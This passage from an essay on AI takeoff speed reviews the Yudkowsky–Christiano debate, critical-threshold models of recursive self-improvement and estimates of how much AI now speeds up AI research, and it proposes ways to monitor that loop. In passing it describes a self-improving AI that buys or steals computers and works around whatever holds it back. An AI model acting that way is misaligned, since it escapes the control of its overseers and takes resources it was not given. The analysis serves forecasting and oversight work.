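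The growth sign is hard to use as a test because Christiano wins if output grows by 10% in a year, but Yudkowsky can win only when the world ends without such growth. Christiano said they would need some way to give Yudkowsky credit earlier. He also thought the sign might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky saw only a little value in hearing six months before the end that he had been right, but Christiano said he personally cared a lot about those six months.

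The sign from mathematics comes earlier but is less closely connected to takeoff. It tests whether Christiano underestimates how quickly AI can improve at a difficult task. Someone could make that mistake and still be right that weaker AI will transform the economy before stronger AI arrives. Alexander hadn't followed how the bet connected to the rest of the dispute, but recommended a small update towards Yudkowsky if AI succeeded.

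Christiano said that he and Yudkowsky had found no clean claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would resolve in time. This matters because the main way to refute a view is to observe something that would be very unlikely if the view were true.

The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano changed some readers' minds. In an informal poll of 35 people, on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 before reading the exchange to 7 after. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about four points, to 69%. Nobody had observed anything new about AI in the meantime. People updated because they found Yudkowsky's reasons better than they had expected, which is legitimate, but it doesn't help settle whether the two views can be tested against each other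 early.

### Near-term agreement among other forecasters

People with very different expectations have since written down what they agree on. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within about a year. *AI as Normal Technology*, written the same year by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Later in 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

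They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, and to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, perhaps while still regularly failing at mundane tasks. They disagreed about how soon strong AGI is likely to arrive and how quickly it would change the world.

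On this evidence, two camps can hold opposite views about the next decade and share nearly all their expectations about the period before AGI. But neither camp holds Christiano's view. He expects AI short of human level to bring growth of tens of per cent a year, which no ordinary technology has done. The signatories agreed partly by leaving out the possibility that he thinks most likely. How directly they contradict him depends on how they defined strong AGI, since a very demanding definition would allow AI that falls short of it to cause great changes.

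The Forecasting Research Institute (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried to find near-term disagreements more systematically. It brought together 22 people with opposed views about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and the sceptical group 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. On average, they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point, or 5%.

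The study concerned risk, and people can disagree about risk while agreeing about takeoff speed. Christiano says his worry about AI has little to do with how fast takeoff is. The result is still relevant because the participants tried hard to find the kind of question that Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for, with much more time and structure. The study does not explain why the best questions were so weak. The groups may have expected similar things by 2030, or they may have expected different things without thinking the differences mattered much for 2100. Yudkowsky's account of his dispute with Christiano fits the first explanation, but much of what the two men said to each other fits the second.

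### Whether takeoff has begun

Some people think it is too early to have any evidence about takeoff speed. In a recent discussion, one participant asked what in the eight years since Christiano's essay could have changed anyone's mind. World output hasn't doubled in four years, and AI has had no discernible effect on its growth. By Christiano's definition, takeoff has not started, so nobody has had much chance to see whether it is slow. On this view, the earlier debate was mostly about how quickly things would move once AI was far more advanced than today's systems.

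Another participant replied that takeoff has begun, but under conditions few people expected. People used to picture AGI arriving some time before superintelligence. Instead, existing systems fall short of AGI but do things most people once thought would require it, and they already make programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first participant answered that Christiano's claim concerned society as a whole. Weaker AI was supposed to transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived, and the world clearly hasn't been transformed yet. If takeoff has begun, or if AGI is only a few years away, Christiano would call this takeoff fast.

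Both halves of that argument are sound. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output happens in 2029. For the takeoff to be slow, output must double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grows by about 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it will have to grow by 37% in each of the next two years, which almost nobody expects. But if the one-year doubling happens in 2045, people who hold either view would expect ordinary growth in 2026.

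The missing growth is therefore evidence against a transformation that is both soon and slow. It doesn't favour the fast view in general, because people can also explain it by expecting the transformation later. By Christiano's test, someone confident that AGI will arrive by 2029 should already have moved most of the way to expecting a fast takeoff.

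## Critical thresholds in AI self-improvement

Anyone who expects AI to have little effect on the world until an abrupt takeoff needs to explain why the cause of the takeoff wouldn't have visible effects earlier. Yudkowsky's explanation is a critical threshold in feedback strength, which is how much a gain in AI capability raises the rate of further gains, after allowing for research getting harder. The effect of each gain shrinks from one development cycle to the next below the threshold and grows above it. If AI research could cross the threshold without much changing beforehand, the years before takeoff could look ordinary.

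### The chain reaction comparison

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written during Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, illustrates the threshold with Chicago Pile-1, a stack of uranium and graphite in which physicists led by Enrico Fermi started the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9, then 1,000 splits lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, they lead to 1,100, then 1,210, and the reaction keeps growing.

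Each layer the team added raised k, because a neutron had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team laid the 57th layer and then slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. At the rod's last setting, k was 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes.

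Yudkowsky argued that someone without Fermi's theory might have expected 57 layers to behave much like 56. He suggested asking the same question about a self-improving AI, namely how many further improvements one improvement leads to on average. He called the comparison inexact, since an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice and has to find a new one each time.

A week later he drew a stronger conclusion in another post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to a later summary, he argued that a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or explode when applied to itself, and is extremely unlikely to produce anything like human-scale progress. The argument is plausible if feedback strength could take almost any value, because steady progress needs a value very close to the threshold. Progress fizzles out below that value and accelerates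 above it.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes what the world might look like for different values of k. With k well below 1, returns shrink quickly and AI never replaces most skilled people. For example, if an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back only the natural logarithm, 6.908 units, reinvesting those units raises the return to just 6.915. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, a view Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson. With k far above 1, the first system to get lasting returns from improving itself rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computers, and pulls far ahead before anyone builds a new chip factory.

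Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy about AI. He pointed out that an AI might work around whatever was holding it back, while uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out.

The pile had a second threshold, which is relevant to how fast a takeoff could be. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fragments of split atoms decay. Counting only the immediate neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, puts the gap between a controllable reactor and an explosion at about 0.65%.

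Improvements in AI also take effect at different speeds. A better chip design takes years and a better training method takes months, but an AI might change its own software in hours. If AI research crossed the threshold only with the help of the slow improvements, takeoff could still last for years. The abrupt takeoff Yudkowsky describes requires the quick improvements to be enough to cross it by themselves. Nobody knows how far apart those two points are for AI, and the gap of half a per cent in uranium is not evidence about it.

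### When acceleration sustains itself

Economists have since expressed the threshold in terms of quantities that an AI company could measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which is higher when training a system to a given level takes less computing. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.

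The elasticity E is the percentage change in the rate at which researchers improve A when A rises by 1%, with the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs held fixed. If E is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^E. The growth rate of A is the rate of improvement divided by A, so it is proportional to A^(E−1).

If E is 0.8, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 13%. If E is 1.2, each doubling raises it by 15%. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 20 years when E is 0.8, ten years when E is 1, and just under six years when E is 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues call the case above 1 self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs.

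Without help from AI, E contains only self-feedback, the effect of earlier discoveries on later ones. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier by supplying tools, or harder by using up the easy ideas. Economists have estimated this term to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so those industries need more and more researchers to keep growing steadily. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find it too low to sustain acceleration without another feedback loop.

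AI supplies the further loop, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. A 1% gain in A has to pass through both links, so the strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities:

E = self-feedback + (response of capability to algorithms × response of research to capability)

Suppose self-feedback is 0.4, capability responds to algorithms with an elasticity of 0.8, and research responds to capability with an elasticity of 0.5. Then E is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the last elasticity rises to 0.8, E becomes 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04, and growth accelerates. In this example, AI crosses the threshold because one link became stronger, without any new kind of AI. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI research is still below the threshold but moving towards it.

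Full automation of AI research isn't part of the condition. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues answer that an AI could do all the research and still fall short of the threshold if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. E could also pass 1 while people are still doing part of the work.

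Yudkowsky asked for one of these elasticities in a December 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. A reader had told him that computer chips already improve themselves, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked how much slower chip progress would be if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much faster it would be if someone gave them sealed computers from 2018. He admitted that he couldn't answer. His questions matter because nearly every technology helps to improve itself to some degree, so the existence of a loop settles little.

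### Why an acceleration might stop or stay out of sight

An acceleration in AI progress may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of research much more than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's computing to zero, the total only halves. The self-improvement loop can also weaken when human judgement, computing for experiments, or good data becomes scarce.

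*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a post in which Hanson made a similar argument from history. He noted that groups of tools often help to improve one another, and he called the resulting bursts storms of mutual improvement. He wrote that these storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of history have lasted long enough to change the world's growth rate much. This is a reason to expect that most crossings of the threshold will have little effect, though a rare one could matter a great deal.

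Cunningham and colleagues also describe how algorithmic efficiency could accelerate inside an AI company while output outside it grew as usual. The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. These are easier to train than many others, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. An AI might therefore become extremely good at optimising code while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

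This gives Yudkowsky's view another reason to expect little economic change before takeoff, besides regulation and slow adoption. But the same mechanism makes an abrupt transformation less likely, because an AI that improves only at optimising code might never learn to do much else.

AI revenue can also help self-improvement pass the critical threshold. If companies spend what AI earns on computing and data, AI gets better and earns more, which adds another feedback loop to the one in which AI helps improve algorithms. Together, the loops can pass the threshold even if the algorithmic loop alone would not. If the revenue loop is needed, AI must already be earning enough to pay for much more computing when it crosses the threshold, so its economic effects would be visible by then. This is close to what Christiano expects. The fast view is more plausible if the algorithmic loop can pass the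 threshold on its own.

### A threshold with a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studied what a crossing would look like to someone watching AI progress. He defines a reproduction number, R:

R = (share of the gain transmitted × recursive gain) / rate at which research hardens

The recursive gain is how much a small increase in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of this gain reaches the next system, because someone must test, approve and build in what the AI produced. The rate of hardening is how quickly research gets less productive as the easy improvements run out. R is the recursive gain times the share that gets through, divided by the rate of hardening. If the recursive gain is 3, half of it gets through, and the rate of hardening is 2, then R is 0.75. If the company speeds up its reviews so that 80%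 gets through, R rises to 1.2, which crosses the threshold of 1 without any change to the model.

In simple cases, Burtsev's threshold is the same as Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Self-feedback below 1 means that research gets harder, at a rate of 1 minus the self-feedback. In the earlier example that rate is 0.6, so R rises from 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, to 0.64/0.6, or 1.07, when the link strengthens.

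Burtsev then adds a delay, since a better AI speeds up research only after people have built and deployed it. Suppose a laboratory makes a one-off improvement that puts it slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Two things happen to that lead. It shrinks because the laboratory now faces harder problems, and it grows because the improvement helps research after the delay. Let s be the speed of progress multiplied by the rate of hardening. Then:

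change in the lead per year = −s × (lead now) + s × R × (lead one delay ago)

Take s as 1 per year, which means that without feedback the lead would lose 63% of its size in a year, and take the delay as half a year. To find how fast the lead grows, suppose that it grows exponentially at a rate g. Substituting this into the equation gives:

g + 1 = R × e^(−g/2)

For R = 2 the solution is g = 0.53, which makes both sides equal to about 1.53. A quantity growing at that rate doubles in about 0.693/0.53 = 1.3 years.

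| R | What happens to a small lead |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Halves in about 10 years |
| 1.1 | Doubles in about 11 years |
| 1.5 | Doubles in about 2.4 years |
| 2 | Doubles in about 1.3 years |

The first two rows lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but nobody could tell them apart by watching for a year or two. The growth rate passes smoothly through zero as R passes 1, so nothing abrupt happens at the threshold. These numbers depend on s, which nobody has measured. In Burtsev's scenarios s starts at 1/12 per year, and at that value a lead at R = 2 would take about nine years to double.

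More researchers or chips would make progress faster, but in this model they don't change R, because they speed up the hardening and the feedback equally. However fast research goes, the lead can multiply by at most R in each delay. With a half-year delay and R = 1.1, the lead takes at least 3.6 years to double.

Burtsev also simulated whole trajectories. He puts today's AI at 0 on a capability scale and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He set the pace so that AGI would take 24 years to arrive without feedback. In his weak scenario, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI. In his strong scenario, R is 3.75 from the start. He chose these settings to show how the mechanisms work, not to make forecasts. The capability levels in this table come from solving his equation for the early years, and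 the arrival dates are the ones he reports.

| | No feedback | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability after 1 year | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| After 2 years | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| After 3 years | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| After 4 years | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| AGI arrives after | 24 years | 12.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Superintelligence arrives after | 96 years | 24.7 years | 4.95 years |

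For two years, a graph of capability would look almost the same in a world without feedback as in one less than three years from superintelligence. The strong-feedback case is clearly different by the third year, about 18 months before AGI. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the two kinds of world can look alike until late.

Fast progress does not prove that R has passed 1 either. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, R never gets above 0.2, and feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Measurements inside one company can also mislead. Suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, and each receives another 0.25 from each of the others through published research, shared software and people changing jobs. Together they have an R of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. The industry would be past the threshold, but each laboratory would measure only 0.6 if it looked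 at its own loop alone.

### How quiet the approach would be

Whether AI crosses a critical threshold smoothly is a separate question from how much happens before that point, and the fast view needs very little to happen until then. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, by AI Impacts, explains that the nuclear comparison concerns a single pile, not the greater power of nuclear bombs over earlier explosives. It describes a pile in which little happens as people add material, until the pile reaches a critical mass and the reaction outpaces its builders. This picture makes a quiet period before takeoff seem natural.

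A neutron counter can detect activity in a nuclear pile that is still below its critical mass. Suppose that in AI self-improvement, one unit of outside effort causes k further units of gain in the next cycle, k² in the one after, and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1−k) when k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the loop doubles the effect of the original effort. At k = 0.9 it multiplies it by 10, and at k = 0.99 by 100. Burtsev's equation has the same property, with R in place of k, if the outside effort is steady.

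Yudkowsky contrasted a nuclear pile at k = 0.9994 with one at 1.0006. A pile below k = 1 multiplies its spontaneously produced neutrons by 1/(1 − k), which is nearly 1,700 at 0.9994. A counter would show clear activity in that pile, but unlike in the pile at 1.0006, the neutron level eventually stops rising.

Fermi's team saw this on the day of the experiment. They pulled out the rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and settled at a new height. Fermi pointed to where the line on the graph would level off, and it leveled off there. After more measurements and calculations, he told the team that the last step would make the line climb without leveling off. He had already calculated the critical layer, and the counts confirmed that the pile was behaving as he expected.

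The method needs little theory. If k rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the settled neutron level is 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10. Extending that curve by eye gives a badly wrong prediction for the next step. But the reciprocals are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a straight line that reaches zero exactly where the reaction becomes self-sustaining. Engineers who start up reactors still plot the reciprocal for this reason. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 against trusting the neutron graph to keep behaving as it had before. He was right about the raw graph, but plotting the reciprocals of the same readings shows the threshold approaching.

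This is harder with AI because a gain takes many cycles to have its full effect. The table shows what one unit of outside improvement has grown to, assuming each cycle takes half a year.

| Gain per cycle, k | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 19 | No limit |

After two years, an observer with noisy data couldn't tell whether k was 0.9 or 1.1, but could tell that it was well above 0.5, because the loop would already have multiplied the value of each improvement by four to six. Observers should therefore be able to see k approaching 1, though perhaps not the exact moment it crosses, provided that k rises gradually and somebody measures it.

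If k takes five years to rise from 0.5 to 1 and each cycle lasts half a year, researchers have ten cycles in which to notice AI doing more and more to improve its successors. If k rises that far in five months, it reaches 1 before even one cycle finishes, so no results can show it approaching. Fermi controlled how fast k rose by moving the control rod. In AI, greater capability can itself raise k, and a company might add a great deal of capability in one training run.

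The measurements also have to reach the people who need them. An AI company can see how much its models speed up its own research, while outsiders see product releases, prices and economic statistics. Outsiders might see only another year of ordinary growth, which supports neither view, even if a measurement made inside the company that year strongly supported one of them.

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post objected that the story of Fermi didn't help his case, because Fermi had a powerful theory and a precise prediction, while Yudkowsky was only warning Hanson that theories can miss surprises. Another reader replied that Hanson wasn't like Fermi either, since he was drawing a rough line through a few historical events. That reader also thought Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical model for quantifying his predictions. Cunningham et al. and Burtsev have now supplied models, but not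 yet reliable numbers, and Burtsev treats all the quantities in R as assumptions.

*If Anyone Builds It* draws a different lesson from Fermi's pile. It argues that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood neutrons, and that people are nowhere near understanding AI as well. Theory matters because measurements can't reveal an effect that starts only at a higher level. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because one of its ingredients, lithium-7, turned out not to be inert. An AI laboratory could track k carefully and still be surprised by a similar effect. This is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating, but not a reason to expect no measurable signs before the threshold.

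### The time round the loop

In some models of self-improvement, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. In the earlier example where E is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that reaching infinity in finite time depends on treating improvement as continuous, although each improved system takes time to build.

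Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time one trip round the feedback loop takes the generation time. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each loop adds the square of the current level. Capability is 6 after one loop, then 42, then 1,806, then more than 3 million. With half-year loops, that takes two years, and capability is still finite after any finite number of loops. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability reaches infinity after half a loop, which is three months, before the first improved system has arrived.

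For capability to reach infinity in finite time, infinitely many loops must fit into a finite period, so the generation time (the time each loop takes) must shrink towards zero fast enough. If each loop takes half as long as the one before, like Christiano's shrinking doubling times, they all fit into a finite period. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability stays finite however much each loop adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the loop times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

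Ord takes his illustration from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. Each doubling of computer speed makes the researchers work twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling, so speed reaches infinity in finite time. Chip factories can't keep shortening their schedules indefinitely. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time for any loop important to AI can approach zero, since training a model or running an experiment always takes some time. Some loops are quick, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but he expects their gains to level off if the model itself doesn't change.

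If the generation time has a minimum and each loop multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth speeds up while the loops get shorter, settles into a fast exponential, and later slows as AI approaches some ceiling. Ord doesn't conclude that this would be safe. A tenfold speed-up in research would compress ten years of progress into one, even if nothing else about the curve changed.

The result matters more for takeoffs that last days than for those that last a year. If the main loop takes three months, a takeoff lasting a week would have to happen within one cycle. That would require either a single new system enormously more capable than the last or much quicker loops. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI rewriting its own software relies on quick loops, so Ord's doubts about them directly challenge it. A takeoff of one or two years requires neither, and it would still be fast by Christiano's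 test if nothing large came before it.

Generation time is also easier to measure than most of the quantities in these models, because a company knows when it began work on a system and when that system began to help with the next one. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report generation time, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. A steep fall in this time would mean that gains could compound more often.

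He is less hopeful about proving that an explosion is under way. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached, so an elasticity above 1 over the observed range is only limited evidence. Noise makes the problem worse near the threshold, where small differences in feedback strength lead to very different outcomes.

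The choice of metric can also mislead. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. That length could go to infinity merely because the AI had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, even if it still couldn't do much of what people can.

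## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is now

If people could measure how strongly AI speeds up AI research, they might see the critical threshold coming before human-level AI arrives. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this, using the few figures laboratories had published. They concluded the feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger.

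### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Past score gains from more training computing suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model trained on the same chips. Each past doubling of research effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency, so to sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must double the laboratory's research effort. That is roughly 15% more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

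One estimate of the actual figure is based on how much has changed since early 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, together with its programming agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not shown convincingly that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about tenfold to reach the threshold.

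Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineers still need computing power for experiments, so research as a whole speeds up less than their own work does.

However, 9% is an average, and the current value may be higher. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the gain would have been 6% per point at first and 19% at the end, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

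The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. This table shows the thresholds their formula gives for other published estimates of efficiency growth, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
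|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% is already past the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than threefold, each unit of it produces less progress, and the threshold is higher.

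The weakest input is how much research effort rises with capability. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on this and suggest estimating it from spending. By an older estimate, improving a model by one point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If a laboratory spends its money well, the gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers. A 15% gain would therefore require a share of at least half, and even a 9% gain would require about 30% or more. No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which is another reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

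They ask laboratories to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, how they divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most useful evidence on the weakest input would come from a randomised trial that gave some researchers a more capable model than others. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

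### Returns to software research

Researchers use r for the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, so assuming one doubling of efficiency per doubling of effort means assuming that r is 1. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, explains why r matters. After AI research is fully automated, better software does the work of additional researchers, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

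Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and put r between 0.5 and 2, after adjusting for limits on computing power for experiments. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers have estimated 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language-model estimate is the most relevant, and its range, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. But most of these figures come from periods when people did nearly all the research, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can replace human researchers.

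Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration. Its estimates are about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, 80% for one in which AI and robots build more chips, and 90% for all three loops together. These figures assume that AI has already automated the relevant work and that people don't deliberately slow it down.

If software alone isn't enough to drive the acceleration, it will also require making far more chips. That would take enormous investment and many robots, so the visible economic build-up Christiano expects would be more likely.

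Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that using r, the returns to research, assumes that the quality and quantity of researchers are interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks without supplying more total labour. The feedback loop sustains itself only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both.

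To measure capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI automates short tasks before long ones and uses METR's data on how long tasks take skilled people. On these assumptions, each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares the yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed level of performance, about 2.5-fold, with the yearly growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. That return is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

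Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the range of published evidence. The returns on capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only the return on capability did in 37%, only the return on efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which might be a serious bottleneck.

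Tadepalli's result doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the feedback is strong enough now. Tadepalli asks where the loop would end up if past rates of improvement continued. A laboratory could be well below the threshold today and still be on course to cross it.

Tadepalli's work also suggests that outsiders could usefully watch the rate of efficiency progress. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, more than all the other inputs together. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth. The main evidence on this rate comes from public prices of models that anyone can download and run. Those prices may be a poor guide to the most advanced models, which laboratories can keep private.

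### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* AI did at least a large part of more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area where it worked fully autonomously.

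Anthropic sorted its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated each one using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks any leading developer could produce the same series from its own data. The series would be much more useful if several developers did this with outside checks.

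The index measures a share of work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger, but the work that remains slow limits it. By June, human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

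Anthropic had also found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. After the Mythos Preview survey, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood, an AI safety group, guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and thinks a fortyfold speed-up would do much more than double it. If Redwood is right, either the staff overestimated their productivity or Anthropic was already close to a doubling. Staff surveys are weak evidence, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement of what an earlier model could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

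The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and that, on OpenAI's data, AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. His estimate may be closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it looks. A gain of 9% is a little over half the threshold, but the METR survey's figures would leave the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how far to believe engineers who say AI has made them four times as productive.

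Later reports suggest that the feedback is stronger. METR examined Anthropic's internal progress using non-public data, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes its main findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic acknowledged soon afterwards that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. If so, Anthropic's earlier finding is out of date.

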